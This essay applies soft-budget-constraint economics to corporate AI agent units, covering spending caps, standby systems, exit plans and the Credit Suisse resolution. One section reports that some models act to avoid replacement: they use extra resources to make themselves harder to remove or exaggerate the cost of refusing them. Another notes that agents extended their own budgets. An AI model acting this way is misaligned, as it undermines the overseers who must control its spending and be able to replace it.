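Others doubt that the subsidies are real. Judith Chevalier's *What Do We Know About Cross-subsidization?* (2004) looked at pairs of companies before they merged. Their investment already showed patterns that other researchers had taken as evidence of subsidies between divisions, even though the companies were still separate and could not have been subsidising each other. The patterns may therefore reflect which kinds of business tend to merge. Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips (2002), using data on individual American factories, found that most conglomerates' growth across industries was consistent with efficient allocation.

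Chevalier's result is a serious problem for studies that compare divisions' investment with their apparent prospects, but less of a problem for Lamont, who looked at what happened when a company suddenly had less money. In *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spin-Offs* (2002), Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and David Scharfstein followed divisions that became independent and found that the divisions' investment then tracked opportunities in their industries more closely. This also suggests that the parent companies had been weakening the divisions' response to those opportunities, though a company may choose to spin off a division just when it is about to change.

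Even a real subsidy does not necessarily mean that the budget is soft. A head office might support a weak division because it expects better years, or because other divisions need what it makes. None of this research observed whether divisional managers had counted on the money. It therefore supports the idea that companies sometimes subsidize weak units, but is weaker evidence on whether those units behaved worse as a result.

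### What the accounts don't show

Rescues are an unreliable measure of softness in any of these settings. A unit may overspend all year because it is sure of help, then not need a rescue because orders happen to fall in the autumn. Its accounts would look the same as a careful unit's. A large grant is consistent with a hard budget if the funder agreed to it in January and does not increase it later.

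Companies can also rescue a unit without recording a rescue. The wholesaler's chief executive might charge the unit's October computing to another department, let it pay a supplier late, or set a higher budget in January because she knows it will overspend. A researcher who counted only extra payments would conclude that the unit's budget constraint had hardened in the year she rescued it.

Managers' responses to an early overrun, like the order-routing unit's in April, would be better evidence. The company could also ask managers privately in January how likely they think a rescue is, then compare their answers with what they do. They have a reason to lie, but it would be a bad sign if they said they expected a rescue and also ignored their unit's spending figures.

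### Three reasons an AI unit might overspend

The tests above involve people who can form an expectation and act on it. Similar spending by an AI unit could have at least three causes.

People may send more work to a unit because it never seems to run out. An unnamed AI firm told analysts at the bank UBS that its spending on Anthropic's models had risen from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July, or about 75% a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'You just hired a million bad employees'*). The firm was not reducing use because "we don't want people to stop using it", but it had started sending alerts when monthly spending passed a threshold and planned to keep administrative staff off the most expensive models.

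This doesn't yet show a soft budget constraint, because a firm that sets no limit can't relax one, and the work may have been worth the money. It would show one if the alerts went off every month and managers learned that nothing happened as a result. The article also describes an essay by George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia. He blames waste on unclear instructions, which make agents call themselves repeatedly to correct their mistakes. This is a separate cause, because a manager with a hard budget could give unclear instructions too.

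Second, training may reward results without counting the resources used to get them. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of tasks with 10,000 tokens each, or 82% with 50,000. If training rewards only solved tasks, it will favour the longer method. But if each solution is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $10, the shorter method nets an average of 70 cents per task and the longer one only 32. An agent trained on results alone behaves as if *p* were 1, although it may have no beliefs about rescue.

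Third, a model may act to avoid being replaced. Some models have done this in laboratory tests designed to bring it out. Such a model might use extra resources to make itself harder to remove, or exaggerate what the company would lose by refusing it. This is the most worrying of the three but has the least evidence from ordinary work, so it would be a mistake to assume it whenever an agent overspends.

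The difference matters because refusing would not affect the three equally. Suppose the chief executive convinces everyone that there will be no rescue this year.

| Cause of the spending | Likely effect of ruling out a rescue |
|---|---|
| People expect her to pay | They send the unit less work or make it cheaper to run |
| Training didn't charge for resources | Little, until somebody changes the agent's training or settings |
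| The model acts to avoid replacement | Hard to predict, and it may try harder because the threat is now real |

The first cause is closest to Kornai's theory. In the second case, the head of logistics can still respond for the agent, for example by giving it a cheaper model or stopping it after a fixed number of attempts. The unit's behavior will then depend on his expectations.

### How agents respond to budgets

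Ramp's coding agents readily extended their own budgets but never requested more. This fits the second cause better than the first, because an agent counting on its funder's generosity would presumably have asked at least once.

If training causes the overspending, penalizing resource use during training should reduce it. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette tried this in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded correct answers, but gave less reward to those that were long compared with the model's other correct answers to the same question. A single number set how heavily length counted. The trained models used considerably fewer tokens and kept most of their accuracy. The tests used reasoning problems, so they don't show that the habit would last through months of routing orders, but they suggest that developers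 can train a model to respond to something like prices.

Agents don't always use everything they are offered, either. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with different limits on how many times they could use their tools. Unlike Kornai's managers, who would probably have known they had money left, the agents seemed unaware of their remaining budget and soon stopped improving, so raising the limit did little by itself. They made better use of the budget when they were kept informed of how much was left.

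Showing an agent its budget helped in that experiment but did not prevent Ramp's agents from overspending. The two results are compatible because knowing how much is left can help an agent plan without giving it a reason to save. An approver should therefore not assume that showing an agent its budget makes that budget hard.

In a third experiment, *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business with money that could run out. Each agent started with $500 and owed a fee of $2 a day, and the simulation ended if it could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Some agents made good profits, but even the better ones occasionally misread delivery schedules, forgot their orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These agents wasted money under a hard budget constraint, so waste alone is poor evidence that an agent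 expects to be rescued.

### How to test whether an expected rescue matters

None of these experiments varied how likely the agent thought a rescue was. A simulated business would be a good way to test this. Each agent could get 100 credits for a year's work, choose between an expensive and a cheap model for each job, and be scored on the value of its work plus any credits left at the end. Before starting, it would read a history of ten earlier units that had run short.

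| Group | Credits at the start | What happened to the ten earlier units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All had to stop |
| 2 | 100 | Five received 40 more credits and five had to stop |
| 3 | 100 | All received 40 more credits |
| 4 | 140 | All had to stop |

The researchers would compare spending in the first few months, before any agent had run out. If group 3 spent more than group 1, the history of rescues would have changed its behaviour. But an agent that expects another 40 credits might sensibly spend more simply because it expects to be richer. To separate this effect from a weaker reason to save, group 4 has as many credits as group 3 expects, but keeps any it saves. The rescue should cover only the shortfall, up to 40 credits, and the history should make this clear. An agent in group 3 that expects to need some of those 40 credits then has no reason to save them, because it would receive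 fewer if it ran less short. If group 3 used the expensive model for easy jobs more often than group 4 did, the expectation of rescue would have weakened its reason to save.

The difference between groups might be small. If 50% of agents overspent in one group and 60% in another, the researchers would need about 400 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also tell every group that overspending is unwelcome, because an agent might otherwise take past rescues as permission to overspend.

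A second version of the experiment could include the manager who sets up the agent. Researchers would give the history of rescues to the manager, the agent, both or neither. If spending rose only when the manager had read the history, the soft budget would be affecting spending through the manager, as it did in Hungary. If spending rose when only the agent had read it, the agent would have formed its own expectation of rescue, and the company would need to consider what its AI units can learn from its old budget records.

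## What would make a refusal credible?

Hardening a budget means changing what the approver will want to do when she has to decide. Announcing refusals more firmly doesn't change that. A chief executive whose refusals nobody believes could tell the whole company and the board in January that this time she means it, but she would still lose just as much in October if order routing stopped. A manager who has worked out that loss has no reason to behave differently.

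Guo's model of a province and its towns makes the same point with a formula. A province that has not bound itself in advance waits to see a town's shortfall, *G*, and then weighs the cost of paying against the harm of leaving the gap. It pays

(*χG* − *α*) / (*κ* + *χ*),

where *χ* measures the harm from an unfilled gap, *α* the basic cost of paying, and *κ* how fast that cost rises with the size of the payment. With invented values of 3, 0.6 and 1, a shortfall of $1 million brings $600,000 and a shortfall of $2 million brings $1.35 million. Each extra dollar of overspending therefore earns the town 75 cents. The province's earlier promises don't appear in the formula.

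An announcement can still help if going back on it would be embarrassing enough, but refusing order routing would cost the chief executive $11 million, while rescuing it would cost $3 million.

### Better uses for the money

Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland argued in the late 1990s that banks rescue bad borrowers more readily when they have few good new ones. A bank that funds a rescue gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere, so better new projects make refusal more attractive.

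A competing project makes a refusal credible only when the chief executive doesn't have enough money to fund both. In the version of the returns unit that earns $1.6 million, spending another $1 million to finish it gains her $0.6 million, while scrapping it recovers $0.5 million. If she has only $1 million left and somebody proposes a new project that costs $1 million and returns $1.2 million, she refuses the rescue, because scrapping the unit and funding the new project gains $0.7 million. But if she can find a second million, she will fund both and gain $0.8 million.

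Rationing computing can make a refusal more credible. Dewatripont and Maskin note that Yingyi Qian used their approach to explain how soft budgets contribute to shortages under socialism. A shortage can also discourage rescues, because giving a scarce input to a failing project takes it from somebody else who wants it. If a company fixes its total computing for the year, the manager of every other AI unit has a reason to oppose a rescue. This stops working once the chief executive can rent more computing. It also doesn't restrain a unit that everyone agrees must be served first, as is the case with order routing.

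Devolving spending decisions is another way to discourage bailouts. Qian and Roland (1998), in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, consider local governments that compete for mobile capital or workers. This competition means each government gives up more when it bails out an inefficient project, because it could have spent the money on attracting that capital or those workers. A company could get a similar effect by giving each regional division its own budget and letting the divisions compete for new investment. A division head who spends $300,000 rescuing an AI unit then has $300,000 less to spend on improving her results.

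Qian and Roland also find that budgets may harden when a central body controls the money supply while local governments control spending, because their interests conflict. In a company, the finance director could fix the total amount of computing and the division heads could divide it. The arrangement fails if the finance director also takes the blame for late orders, or if a division that runs out can appeal to a chief executive who is unwilling to let its work stop.

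These methods suit units whose rescue is only slightly better than their closure. The chief executive would refuse order routing the $3 million only if another use of the money were worth more than $11 million.

### A lender who cannot pay alone

Dewatripont and Maskin propose dividing the money among lenders who don't share what they know. Their argument depends on how carefully a lender looks after a poor project, which affects the project's chance of success.

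Suppose a finished project pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A lender can make the chance of success *a* by spending 2.5 × *a*² on supervision. If he supplies all the money himself, he does best by choosing an 80% chance of success. The project then brings in 3.2 on average and supervision costs 1.6, which leaves him 1.6. That is less than the 2 the project needs in total, but more than the 1 he still has to lend, so he finishes it.

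If the original lender has only enough money for the first stage, he must find another lender for the second, who can't see how carefully he has supervised the project. The new lender needs to recover 1 on average, so he must ask for more if he thinks success is less likely. This leaves the original lender with less reason to supervise.

| Chance of success the new lender expects | What he asks for if it succeeds | Chance the original lender would then choose |
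|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 55% |
| 55% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 44% | 2.3 | 34% |
| 34% | 2.9 | 21% |
| 21% | 4.7 | No deal, since the project pays only 4 |

The new lender can work this out, so he never lends. Managers know that nobody will finish a poor project, so those who have one don't propose it. Good projects are unaffected because they finish in one stage.

Whether any lender has spare money matters more than how many lenders there are. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that planners had soft budgets because the centre was too liquid, since it could always print money. A bank that has put everything into two projects can refuse a rescue almost as credibly as a small bank, unless one project does well and its profits can pay for rescuing the other. A chief executive with a large contingency fund has more trouble refusing than one who allocated everything in January, though even the second may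 have spare money by October if another unit has underspent.

A company could require a separate committee to pay for any rescue, but the committee may know as much as the approver because it can read the same logs. A committee that doesn't understand the returns unit might well refuse to rescue it, but one that stands to lose $11 million from an outage in order routing will pay even if it knows little about routing.

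For a unit that valuable, splitting its funding can make matters worse. Dewatripont and Maskin show that when a project is worth rescuing even with a second lender, small lenders don't deter poor managers and supervise poor projects less well than large ones do. Large lenders then drive the small ones out of business. A company that divided responsibility for order routing among several funders might make the same rescues with worse oversight.

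### Two units doing one job

An indispensable unit may have a reason to run itself badly. Segal (1998), in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint*, considers a government willing to subsidise an unprofitable monopoly because its output benefits the public by more than the firm earns in profit. The firm foresees this and invests too little, so that it becomes unprofitable and collects the subsidy. The resulting loss can be many times the usual harm from monopoly prices.

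Limiting the firm's prices may not help, because Segal finds that a price ceiling may soften a monopoly's budget. Suppose departments gain 10 from an AI unit that costs 6 to run, but company rules meant to discipline the unit let it charge them only 5. The unit then runs a deficit every year, even when its manager does everything right, and the chief executive covers it because the work is worth more than it costs. If the manager lets costs rise to 7, she will cover the larger deficit for the same reason.

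Segal also finds that competition can harden budgets in industries where free entry is socially excessive. There, a new firm mostly takes customers from existing firms instead of supplying something people lacked. If it closes, its customers can go back to the other firms, so the harm is limited. A company could likewise split its orders between two routing units, each with enough spare capacity to handle all of them for a while. Having a second unit would look wasteful in an efficiency review, but it would let the chief executive lose either one without halting orders.

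Competition between units tends to weaken, however. If one routes orders better, staff will send it more of them, and the other will lose data, engineers and eventually the capacity to take over. The chief executive then has to support the weaker unit. Unless she decides in advance how much that support is worth, she will have a unit that needs a subsidy and still be unable to refuse the other.

### A standby for order routing

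A cheaper arrangement is to keep a standby, a simpler system that can take over when the main unit stops. The original calculation put the loss from refusing at $11 million. Suppose a tested standby cuts the replacement time to 3 days and the switching cost to $0.5 million, while trained staff can deliver 75% of the value in the meantime. In millions of dollars, the loss becomes

*L* = 0.4 × 3 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.8.

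The chief executive would now lose $0.8 million by refusing a $3 million rescue, so she can refuse and still have some room for error.

| Circumstances | Loss from refusing | Credible refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as planned | $0.8 million | Yes |
| The standby takes 10 days to start | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Staff can't cover any of the work | $1.7 million | Yes |
| Both of these happen | $4.5 million | No |
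| The standby costs $1 million a month to run | At least $3.3 million | No |

The switching cost includes the last row, the cost of running the standby until the new budget begins in January. The main unit would cost $1 million a month over that period, so a standby that costs the same saves nothing, however quickly it starts. With no other switching costs, the standby must cost less than $0.9 million a month. If no system can do the work that cheaply, the unit's budget may have been too small, and the chief executive should raise it.

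Keeping the standby ready also costs, say, $1.2 million a year for testing, computing and an engineer's time. She will have spent that money by October, so it doesn't affect whether her refusal is credible. She has to compare it beforehand with the rescues it would prevent.

If managers believe the refusal and stay within budget, the standby saves $3 million in each year that would otherwise have ended in a rescue. The standby pays for itself if the chance of such a rescue in a given year is above 40%. If they don't believe it and she has to carry out the refusal, she saves only $2.2 million and the chance must be above 55%. Both figures assume that the $3 million was waste and not the cost of extra orders.

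But the standby is also useful when the unit stops for some other reason, such as its model being retired, because it reduces the loss from $11 million to $0.8 million. If the chance of such a stop is 5% a year, this protection is worth about $510,000 a year, and the required chances of a rescue fall to 23% and 31%. A company might reasonably buy a standby as insurance against outages, which would also make the power to refuse cost less.

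The managers can still get up to $0.8 million, because she would rather pay that than switch. If they make four requests of $750,000 and she treats each as the last, they will get the full $3 million. She needs to ask what the unit will cost until January before she grants any request.

### Keeping the standby usable

All this depends on the standby working. Suppose that if it fails, a replacement takes 60 days and the staff cannot cover anything. The loss is then $24.5 million, so the chief executive will pay the $3 million unless she is at least slightly more than 90% sure that the standby will work.

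Rehearsed shutdowns can give her that confidence. An approver who began with no idea whether the standby worked would need nine successes in a row to reach it, by one standard method of estimating an unknown probability from past results. Switching all orders to the staff for a day would cost about $100,000 at 75% coverage. A rehearsal with a tenth of the orders would cost about $10,000, but it wouldn't show whether the full number would overwhelm the staff. Companies also tend to schedule such tests for a quiet day with the engineers standing by. The chief executive would learn much more from a surprise test in a busy week, without help from the people who built the unit, though she may hesitate to order one in December.

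A second supplier can provide the standby, preferably on a different provider's model so that one fault or ban doesn't stop both. Besides a signed contract, the second system needs its own permissions and up-to-date data, and it should handle some real orders every week. The Pentagon eventually moved Claude's work to several models, but the change was not quick even though other suppliers were available. The second supplier may raise its price if it learns that the company is about to switch, so the company should agree the emergency price beforehand.

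Retained skills are vulnerable to cost cuts. Dispatchers waiting for an outage look like surplus staff, and a manager under pressure will probably reassign them. Giving them a regular share of the orders solves this, as long as the share includes some hard ones. If they route only simple orders, they may forget how to do harder tasks, such as booking a refrigerated lorry, and the company may not find out until an outage.

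An exit plan lists the steps, data, credentials and people needed to replace the unit. The head of logistics knows most of this, but a long estimated replacement time protects his budget, so somebody who gains nothing from a long estimate should write the plan, or at least time the steps. The plan also needs updating whenever other units start to use the unit's output, because this adds a spillover that the old plan didn't include.

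### Caps that software enforces

A company can also have software stop a unit at its limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a team whose four research agents ran up a $47,000 bill after two of them got stuck in a loop of clarifications for eleven days. Ye and Tan found that eight widely used tools for building agents already limit things like running time and number of attempts, but none has rules for passing a budget down from one agent to another.

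Their agent contract specifies an agent's inputs and required outputs, the tools it may use, its budget and time limit, what counts as success, and when it must stop. If an agent delegates work to others, their combined budgets can't exceed its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens could give two helpers 40,000 each, but it couldn't then give a third 30,000.

Ye and Tan tested the contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on what they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

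| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contracts cut token use by 90%. Average use without a contract was well below 50,000 tokens but varied widely from problem to problem, so a few runs with very high use probably account for much of the saving. The agents with contracts solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the token cap, the limit on rounds or the updates caused most of the saving.

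In another test, three agents researched 50 topics under a shared budget. The software never allocated more than the total. But one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the software halted it, because the software counts the tokens used in a model call only after the call ends.

Ye and Tan also let agents that finish under budget return the unused part to a shared pool for agents that need more. This makes sense for completing a fixed amount of work. But an agent or its engineer may come to count on the pool, which would soften the individual budgets even if the total stays fixed. The reserve of 10 to 15% that they recommend for unexpected costs could have the same effect.

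A person sets the cap and can usually raise it, so when the order-routing unit reaches it in October, the chief executive faces the same choice as before. The cap may even strengthen the managers' position, because a unit that stops completely has a reversion budget of zero. Guo argues that without a hard legal ceiling, towns will expect to get more than the cap and will make less effort. A company could let its board or a lender control the cap, but they will also be told what the outage is costing.

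A cap that reduces service gradually is usually better, because it keeps the unit running after a refusal. The routing unit could move simple orders to a cheaper model once spending reaches 80% of the budget, and the rest at 95%.

How much this helps depends on how much value the company loses by using the cheaper routing service. Ye and Tan had a model solve logic puzzles with different amounts of time and reasoning. It solved 86% on a medium setting and 70% on the fastest one, about a fifth fewer. If the cheaper service also lost a fifth of the value of routing, using it from October to December would cost the wholesaler about $7.4 million, and the chief executive would lift the cap. If it lost only 5%, the cost would be $1.8 million. That is less than the $2.25 million she would save by refusing, after paying $750,000 to run the cheaper service, so she could keep the cap. The company should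 try the cheaper service on real orders before relying on it.

### Exit plans required by law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and similar firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy, identify alternatives and plan how to move its data and work. It must test the plan, review it periodically, and be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

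Before signing such a contract, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. In the test's terms, these rules aim to shorten the replacement time, improve the fallback and reveal the spillover before the firm becomes dependent. The act is about resilience rather than budgets, but a bank can also refuse a supplier's price if it can safely leave that supplier.

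The act has gaps as a model for AI units. It covers the model or cloud service that a bank rents more clearly than the prompts, memory and working habits the bank has built around it. It also allows a bank to weigh and record the risks of depending on a supplier that is hard to replace, then sign the contract anyway. The quality of the exit plan also depends on how the bank tests it. Having managers talk through an exit costs much less than moving a day's payments to another system, but it is also much less informative.

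Regulators face the same problem when they enforce the rules. European supervisors can designate technology providers as critical to the financial sector, partly based on how hard the providers are to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend their use of a critical provider's service. But ordering banks to leave a provider that many of them can't replace would cause the disruption the act is meant to prevent. Banks may reasonably doubt that an authority would give such an order, so the threat is most believable when they already have good exit plans.

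### Credit Suisse

A similar arrangement for banks has faced a more severe test. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to be able to let large banks fail without paying for them, so they required the banks to prepare resolution plans. These plans set out how the authorities could impose losses on investors while keeping essential services such as payments running. The banks also had to issue debt that the authorities could write off or convert into shares in an emergency.

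Credit Suisse, one of the two big Swiss banks, had such a plan when its customers began withdrawing money rapidly in March 2023, but the authorities did not use it. On 19 March they arranged for UBS, the other big bank, to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in further loans. A week later the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up Credit Suisse under the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

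Her explanation shows that a government can have the authority to act without being willing to use it. Switzerland had the law, the plan and years of preparation, but its government still preferred another course. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, later concluded that a workable resolution had been available. If so, the main difficulty was the spillover. Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier, and nobody could say how investors would react to the first resolution of a global bank. An approver can still fear a very large loss even when a plan makes the likely loss small.

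But Credit Suisse's rescue was harsher than those Kornai's firms received. The state kept the bank's work going, but the bank lost its independence, its shareholders received much less than their shares had recently been worth, and the authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of its bonds. A manager who watched this would not conclude that overspending is safe.

An approver can do something similar with an indispensable AI unit by paying to keep orders moving while putting somebody else in charge, reducing the unit's permissions and starting work on a replacement. She still spends the money in October, but these measures reduce the manager's benefit from being rescued, as the conditions on the Swedish grants probably did, and so give him a reason to avoid needing a rescue.

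Resolution can work when a bank is smaller and a buyer is ready. In June 2017 European authorities took over Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was running out of cash, and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Its shareholders and junior bondholders lost everything, and the state paid nothing. Santander served as a standby, although nobody had kept it for that purpose. But selling a failing bank to a competitor can leave fewer alternatives the next time. Since UBS took over Credit Suisse, Switzerland has had one global bank instead of two, so it would find it harder to refuse UBS than it did to refuse Credit Suisse.

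### The price of a hard budget

The $1.2 million for the standby is the most visible cost. Using the same method for 20 units would cost an approver $24 million a year, and most of those units would never ask for a rescue she couldn't refuse. It makes sense to start with units where refusing would cause a loss well above the likely cost of a rescue, and to check whether several of them could share a standby. But a shared standby may be unable to take over from all of them at once, which matters if they run on the same model.

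A hard budget also stops good requests, such as one for more computing when orders rise. The company could fix the budget per order instead of for the whole year, so that the total rises with the work. But managers may then send orders to the unit even when staff or simpler software could handle them just as well. A per-order budget also adjusts only for volume, so it would still block money for redesigning the unit.

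Ruling out second payments hurts long projects most. Dewatripont and Maskin extend their model by letting able managers choose between a quick project with a moderate return and a slow one that earns much more. The slow project needs a second payment, just as a poor project does, so a system that can't make second payments rejects both.

Suppose three in four managers are able. Their quick project costs $1 million and returns $1.8 million, while their slow one costs $2 million and returns $3.5 million. The other managers have only poor projects, which cost $2 million if finished and return $1.6 million.

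| Policy | What able managers propose | Average gain per manager |
|---|---|---|
| No second payments | Quick projects | $600,000 |
| Second payments | Slow projects | $1,025,000 |

Here the soft budget is better, even though it pays for every poor project. If the slow projects returned only $2.9 million, the soft budget would bring in $575,000 per manager, and the hard budget would be slightly better.

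In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, lenders can settle into either pattern. If lenders are small, able managers choose quick projects, and a large lender entering the market would attract only slow projects from poor managers. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this might help explain why British and American firms seemed to have shorter horizons than German and Japanese firms, which relied more on long relationships with banks. They present this comparison, which dates from the early 1990s, as consistent with their theory, not as a test of it.

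The same thing could happen inside a company. Once a chief executive is known for refusing second payments, her capable managers will stop proposing AI units that take two years to pay off. Most of the requests for more time that she still gets will come from managers whose projects have gone wrong, and each one will seem to confirm that she was right to refuse.
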